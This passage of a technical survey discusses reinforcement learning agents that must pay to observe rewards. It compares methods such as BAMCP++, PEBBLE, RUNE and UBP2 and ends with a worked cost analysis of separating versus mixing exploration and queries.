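When the two phases can be separated, there are practical benefits beyond saving labels. For example, 26 people can work through a batch of 2,600 comparisons at the same time, answering a hundred each. Nobody has to be on call to answer immediately, and Zhan and colleagues point out that the designer can tune and rerun the other stages without an expert at hand.

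The exploration data are also reusable. If the owner wants 50 jobs done, the robot explores once and asks a separate batch of questions for each job. In Kong and Yang's scheme, the number of episodes grows only by a logarithmic factor in the number of jobs. With the earlier figures, 50 jobs take about 140,000 queries but almost no more exploration than one job. For a finite table of states, the exploration phase doesn't use the reward features, so each new job can have its own features. REGIME's recorded pairs, however, work only for rewards that are weighted sums of one set of features, because the algorithm chose the pairs for that set.

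Recent deep-learning systems reuse reward-free data in the same way. They use it to train one network containing a policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of the network's learned features, so choosing a task means choosing the weights. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) choose the weights using a small number of human preferences. They first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and passed its rewards to the network. On two simulated walking tasks, the fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range and matched the true rewards poorly, and the resulting policies earned much less reward than policies given the true rewards.

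Their method searches directly for the weights. There are a few hundred of them, and every local optimum of the search problem is also a global one. The method then adjusts the network to the task, because nobody could know during the training without rewards which features would matter. It beat earlier methods on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks, often with substantially fewer labels.

Results of this kind depend on the dataset used for testing. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that on many standard stored datasets, even a trivial reward function leads to a good policy. A method that seems to need few labels on such a dataset may have learned almost nothing about the reward. The paper also identifies datasets where the reward does matter and adds new ones.

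The usual way to choose the weights in these systems still requires about 50,000 stored states with reward labels, which are easy to get in a simulator but not when a person has to judge each state. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, instead send the pretrained agent back into the environment. The agent keeps a range of plausible weights, follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them, and narrows the range after each reward. Within five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, it matched the performance obtained with 50,000 labels on three simulated robots with four tasks each. Optimism works here because the agent sees its reward at every step. Rupf and colleagues note that an agent that could also choose when to ask for a reward would need even fewer labels.

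## Querying while exploring

An explore-then-specify scheme has to learn the dynamics almost everywhere, because until the agent asks its first question, the reward could be anywhere. Suppose the robot's building has an attic whose hatch opens on one try in 20. A clean attic might be worth 1 and every other room nothing, so the robot has to learn how the hatch behaves and what lies beyond it. Getting inside 100 times takes about 2,000 evenings. One query in the kitchen could make most of those evenings unnecessary. If the owner values a clean kitchen at 0.5, the robot should choose the kitchen over the attic, since a trip to the attic is worth at most 0.05 on average.

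The scheme also does not use what its designers already know about the reward. No plausible owner wants the inside of the boiler cleaned, but the guarantee covers every reward function, including one that rewards cleaning it, so the robot spends evenings preparing for that task.

An agent that queries while it explores can avoid both kinds of waste. But it has to choose questions before it knows the building, so some will be about rooms it can rarely reach. These methods differ mainly in how they weigh uncertainty about the dynamics against uncertainty about the reward.

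### Planning over beliefs

Schulze and Evans handle unknown rewards and unknown dynamics in one calculation by adding the agent's beliefs to its state. For example, being in the study after finding the door open on three tries out of four and never asking about the reward is one state, and the same situation after a query is another. An action's value includes any improvement it brings to later decisions, whether the agent learns about the door or about the owner, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule for queries.

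There are far too many such states to list, so Schulze and Evans start from BAMCP, the simulation-based planner in the vicious circle described earlier. Before each real action, BAMCP simulates many thousands of futures and builds a tree of possible decisions and their average returns. When a simulation goes past the edge of the tree, a simple Q-learner chooses the remaining actions. As the number of simulations grows, the planner's choices approach the best ones given the agent's beliefs.

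With 200,000 simulations, BAMCP almost never queried in a 30-round bandit where an ideal agent is certain to query early, because the Q-learner made no use of the simulated answers. Their improved planner, BAMCP++, makes two changes:

- The Q-learner goes on learning inside each simulation. It starts as a copy of the one trained on real rewards, and then trains on the simulated answers over repeated simulated episodes. If a simulated arm keeps paying, the Q-learner starts to choose it, and the query that revealed this gets the credit.
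- The planner averages several simulated runs from the edge of the tree before it decides which branch to extend. A single noisy run is less likely to make it dismiss a query.

In the same bandit, when runs lasted more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that knew the better arm from the start, minus the cost of three queries. In shorter runs it still queried too little. At 15 rounds, it estimated that not querying was better even after 100,000 simulations. A query in a run that short increases the return only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

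This difficulty also arises without a fee. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on an ordinary problem with two loops of states, where the agent knew the rewards but not the dynamics. BAMCP did very well when the loops were four states long, but as they grew to ten, its performance fell to that of a simple Q-learner. Exploring the better loop is worthwhile because the agent can then go round it many times, and the simulations rarely included those repeated trips.

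The test with several states was a small Late Fork, with two unavoidable actions before the choice that matters and $c = 0.5$. It had two versions, one in which the agent knew where every action led and one in which it didn't. With more than 17 episodes, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return. Over 20 episodes it never queried the unavoidable actions and sometimes queried at the fork, as an ideal agent would. This is a weak test of learning rewards and dynamics together, because even when the dynamics were unknown, the agent knew which actions were available in each state, and so which ones were unavoidable.

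The larger tests compared BAMCP++ with two simpler agents, both Q-learners with an added rule for when to query. First-N queries the reward the first $N$ times it takes each action in each state. MCCH extends the mind-changing cost heuristic to several states. The table gives the average return after query costs.

| Environment | Largest possible return | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
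| 25 random environments, 5 states and 3 actions | Varies | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 30 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 5 steps, 30 episodes | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 5 steps, 50 episodes | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The random environments favour BAMCP++ because its starting beliefs matched the distribution the experimenters drew them from. On Early Fork, its share of the largest possible return fell from 79% to 66% as the run grew from 30 to 50 episodes, while the share of First-N rose from 79% to 86%. The longer run has 250 steps, so the tree of possible futures is much larger, but the planner had the same number of simulations per step. First-N makes unnecessary queries at the start, and a longer run gives it more time to recover the return it loses on them. The task was also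 easy for First-N, since all the rewards were 0 or 1 and a single value of $N$ suited every action. Schulze and Evans expect First-N to do worse where some rewards are much noisier than others.

### Bonuses for uncertain rewards

A planner that loses its advantage at ten states doesn't help with larger problems, such as controlling a robot arm. Methods for large problems instead estimate the agent's uncertainty and add it to the reward as a bonus. They usually have a fixed budget of questions instead of a query cost, and each question asks which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The clips come from stored experience, so the agent doesn't have to return to a state to ask about it.

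*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) begins with a short period of exploration without task rewards, in which the agent receives an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from those in its memory. Exploration comes first because an untrained robot arm twitches at random, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. In the long period that follows, the agent repeatedly requests a batch of comparisons, fits a reward model to all the answers so far, and trains its policy on that model.

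Each new reward model makes the rewards stored in the agent's memory out of date. Earlier systems avoided this problem by learning only from fresh experience, which takes many more environment steps. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the model changes. This requires no new environment steps because the dynamics don't change when the reward estimate does, so an old transition is still good evidence about where an action leads.

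After its first period, PEBBLE has no bonus that sends the agent to places where its reward model is unsure. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add one and call the method RUNE. They train three reward models on the same answers, each from a different random start. The agent's reward at step $t$ is

$$\bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\, \sigma_r(s,a),$$

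where $\bar r$ is the average of the three predictions, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks steadily.

A bonus for novel states would send the robot to different places than RUNE does. If the robot has cleaned the study a hundred times but the owner has never compared two clips of it, the study is no longer novel, but RUNE may still send the robot there if the three reward models disagree about it. A novelty bonus would send the robot to a cupboard it has never opened, even when the models all predict that cupboards don't matter to the owner, and RUNE wouldn't. The models can agree and still be wrong, particularly about states unlike any in the owner's answers.

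RUNE is optimistic about rewards, but it avoids the problem of never querying because it queries on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bonus. The decay of $\beta_t$ also matters because no new answers can bring the models into agreement once the query budget runs out. Without the decay, the agent could keep seeking out the same disagreement.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on MetaWorld, which has simulated tasks for a robot arm. A program generated the answers from the true reward, without errors. The table gives the final success rate, averaged over five runs, first with the larger budget of questions and then with half of it.

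| Task | Larger budget | PEBBLE | With RUNE | PEBBLE, half budget | With RUNE, half budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

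Averaged over the six tasks, RUNE succeeded 95% of the time with half the questions, and PEBBLE succeeded 90% of the time with all of them. With five runs per figure, some of these gaps are small. PEBBLE's success rate of 0.80 on Door Close has a standard deviation of 0.4, as four successes and one complete failure would give, so RUNE's lead there may be due to one run. Liang and colleagues also tried bonuses for novel states, for disagreement between dynamics models and for errors in predicting the next state. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but by less than RUNE did.

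### Leaving the dynamics to another algorithm

The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draws reward weights at random and finds a good policy for them. It tracks uncertainty only about the reward. The ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that finds the policy does any necessary exploration of the dynamics, and the drawn weights define a reward for that algorithm at every step.

This makes the method easy to combine with existing software, but the bound on the number of rounds doesn't count the environment steps that the inner algorithm uses in each round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that, in theory, a reward-free algorithm could efficiently serve as the inner algorithm. The agent would then explore the dynamics once, in a separate phase, and use the same data to plan for each new draw of weights, while still spreading its questions over time. They haven't shown that this works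 in practice.

Their second version asks about stored pairs of episodes in batches. It tracks how much the agent could learn from those pairs with the determinant of the matrix that REGIME uses to score its pairs. The determinant grows as the pairs cover new directions, and when it has grown by a set factor, the agent asks its next batch of questions. For a reward with 10 features, a million rounds and a factor of 2, the bound is about 230 batches if the features of an episode add up to at most 10.

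Selecting pairs doesn't guarantee fewer questions. Earlier work proved that in the worst case, an agent needs a number of answers proportional to the number of rounds $T$ to keep its regret near $\sqrt{T}$. The saving on the pole-balancing task therefore depended on that task, where many pairs gave the agent much the same information. The task was also small, with the version that asked about everything comparing only 150 pairs, five in each of 30 rounds.

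### A bonus for each unknown

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give the agent separate bonuses for the dynamics and for the reward. The agent learns several models of each, and also several estimates of the Q-values. Before every action, it imagines many short sequences of $H$ actions and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q + \lambda_q \sigma^q\big).$$

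Here $\mu^r$ is the average predicted reward, and $\sigma^r$ and $\sigma^d$ measure how uncertain the models are about the reward and the next state. The last bracket does the same for the value of everything after the imagined steps. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training.

The agent chooses its questions by a separate rule, which ranks pairs of clips from the whole memory and prefers those whose predicted rewards are high and uncertain. When the budget of questions runs out, the agent stops planning with bonuses and follows an ordinary learned policy. The timing makes sense because the agent could still correct optimism about the dynamics through experience, but could no longer correct optimism about the reward.

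On ten MetaWorld tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN, another method that doesn't learn the dynamics. These figures are averages over all one million environment steps of training, so faster learning raises them, and they can't be compared with the final success rates in the earlier table. A version of UBP2 with learned dynamics but no bonuses and no special choice of questions scored 62.6%, so learning a model of the dynamics helped very little unless the agent also used its uncertainty.

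Nabail and colleagues also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average success over training |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 76.1% |
| No reward bonus | 75.5% |
| No value bonus | 74.3% |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| No special choice of questions | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The reward bonus made almost no difference on average, and on Door Open the agent did better without it (84.5% against 70.7%). This is likely because the rule for choosing questions already uses the uncertainty about the reward, so the agent gets informative answers without a bonus for seeking them. Most versions had five runs, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference. The drop of about six points without the dynamics bonus is more convincing, and it suggests that even an agent with a reward model benefits from exploring the dynamics for their own sake.

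Nabail and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and their bound has separate terms for the dynamics and the reward. The proof assumes that the models estimate their own uncertainty accurately and that the planner always finds the best sequence of actions. Their deep networks may not satisfy the first condition. The researchers also acknowledge that the role of preference learning in the guarantee could be more explicit. As with RUNE, the answers to queries came from the true reward, not from people.

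### Exploring without following reward estimates

In the corridor with a button and two coins, an agent has to do something that looks bad before it can see a reward, and a bonus added to its reward estimates may be too small to make it do so. Parisi and colleagues' agent explores without using reward estimates. At each step, it finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least. If it has tried that combination fewer than about $\ln t$ times after $t$ steps, it goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. "Clean the study and ask" and "clean the study without asking" count as separate combinations, so the agent has to keep trying both.

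To learn how to reach each combination, the agent trains a separate set of Q-values with an invented reward of 1 for getting there, much as in the reward-free method of Jin and colleagues. These Q-values improve on every step, even when the real reward is hidden.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero if the agent can get from any state to any other. The bound is

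$$\frac{S A D}{t}\,(\ln t + 1),$$

where $D$ is the largest number of steps the agent needs, on average, to reach its goal, and $A$ counts asking and not asking as different actions. In a building with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 800 combinations. If $D$ is 20, the agent may spend up to 24% of a million steps exploring, but only 0.3% of a hundred million.

The agent pays for many answers that can't help it choose a policy, because it asks about unavoidable actions as often as about the fork. By the millionth step, it has tried each combination about 14 times, and so has queried each of the 400 rewards about 14 times, for a total of about 5,600 queries. In the experiments, the agent kept querying after it had found the best policy. The reported returns don't include the query costs, because Parisi and colleagues tested each learned policy separately, with exploration switched off.

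Kazemipour and colleagues criticise this uniform exploration. They give each of their two learners its own episodes: *optimise* episodes for the pessimistic one, and *observe* episodes for the one that seeks out unseen rewards. In an observe episode, the invented reward for trying an action whose reward the agent has never seen includes an upper estimate of the chance that the reward will show. After $n$ tries without seeing it, the estimate is

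$$1 - e^{-b/n},$$

where $b$ is a constant. With $b = 1$, it falls from 63% after one failure to about 10% after ten and 1% after a hundred. The agent keeps trying for a while and then turns to other things, which suits a reward that a broken sensor will never show.

Kazemipour and colleagues order the two kinds of episode differently in theory and in practice. Their theorem puts all the observe episodes at the start, as an explore-first scheme would. In their experiments, the agent used only about $\log k$ of its first $k$ episodes to observe and mixed them with the others. With natural logarithms, that is about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes, although they tuned the base by hand for each environment. The mixed version beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 small test problems and did about as well on the other five. In one problem, pressing a button made rewards visible only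 5% of the time. An agent that knew beforehand how the button worked needed about 30% fewer steps than one that had to learn it.

### Which bonuses make an agent look

These methods give the agent artificial rewards for exploring, but not every such reward makes it choose to look at something informative. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between playing with a display that shows random digits and inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off.

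They worked out the best policy for several artificial rewards exactly, without training. Rewards for rarely seen observations, surprising observations and control over the display all favour playing, even though the random digits teach the agent nothing. A reward for *information gain*, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, favours inspecting whenever later rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the agent gains two bits in total either way, because an agent that only listens will eventually hear any alarm that rings.

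The problem has no query cost and no task, so it is only indirectly relevant to paying to see a reward. It does suggest that a novelty bonus could keep an agent watching noise when it could ask a useful question instead. An agent that seeks information gain would pay even to learn the reward for leaving the dock, which can't change any decision. Planning over beliefs avoids both errors, at least for small problems, because it values an answer only by how much it improves decisions.

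### Choosing between separating and mixing

If the reward lost during learning doesn't matter, the choice between separating and mixing depends on

$$\text{total cost} = p_e \times \text{episodes} + p_q \times \text{queries},$$

where $p_e$ is the price of an episode and $p_q$ is the price of a query. The table uses invented counts for a single task. Exploring fully takes the most episodes and wastes the fewest questions, and mixing from the start does the reverse. The middle row stands for a method like PEBBLE, which explores briefly and then mixes. A query costs $1 throughout.

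| Plan | Episodes | Queries | Simulator, $0.001 an episode | Cheap test rig, $0.20 an episode | Real robot, $5 an episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore fully, then ask | 10,000 | 500 | $510 | $2,500 | $50,500 |
| Explore briefly, then mix | 5,000 | 800 | $805 | $1,800 | $25,800 |
| Mix from the start | 3,000 | 2,000 | $2,003 | $2,600 | $17,000 |

The ranking depends only on the ratio of the query price to the episode price. With these counts, exploring fully is cheapest if a query costs more than about 17 episodes, and mixing from the start is cheapest if it costs less than about 1.7. A clever mixed method may need fewer queries than the table assumes, which would make it cheapest over a wider range of ratios.

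Exploring before asking questions compares better as the number of tasks grows, because the agent can reuse its exploration. On the real robot, exploring once and then asking 500 questions for each of four tasks costs $52,000, while mixing from the start four times costs $68,000. For three tasks, mixing is still slightly cheaper, at $51,000 against $51,500. These figures overstate the cost of mixing a little, because the agent could keep its model of the dynamics between tasks, though that model will be poor wherever the first reward gave the agent no reason to go.

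If each answer takes a day and the agent waits for it before continuing, 2,000 questions asked one at a time take five and a half years. In 40 batches of 50 they take 40 days, and a scheme that fully separates querying from exploration waits only once. For one task on the real robot, mixing the two saves $33,500 before counting the cost of waiting. That saving disappears if each day of waiting costs about $17 when the agent asks one question at a time, or about $860 when it asks in batches. An agent that can keep exploring the dynamics while it waits loses even less.

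Exploring without a reward can be dangerous, because the agent has no reason to avoid hazards such as the top of the stairs. Suppose that a robot exploring this way breaks something worth $250 on one evening in 100, and that a mixed agent, which learns from early answers what to avoid, does so on one evening in 500. Over the four tasks, breakages add $25,000 to the cost of the separated scheme and $6,000 to the cost of mixing. Mixing is then cheaper again, at $74,000 against $77,000.

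The early answers help only if the agent asks about the damage, because it can't learn from a penalty it doesn't see. Mixing queries with exploration doesn't by itself make exploration careful. The method of Parisi and colleagues mixes them at every step, but it would still send the robot to the top of the stairs and have it try every action there about 14 times. If one of those actions can destroy the robot, a price per episode can't capture the risk, and the designers have to block the stairs before the robot starts.
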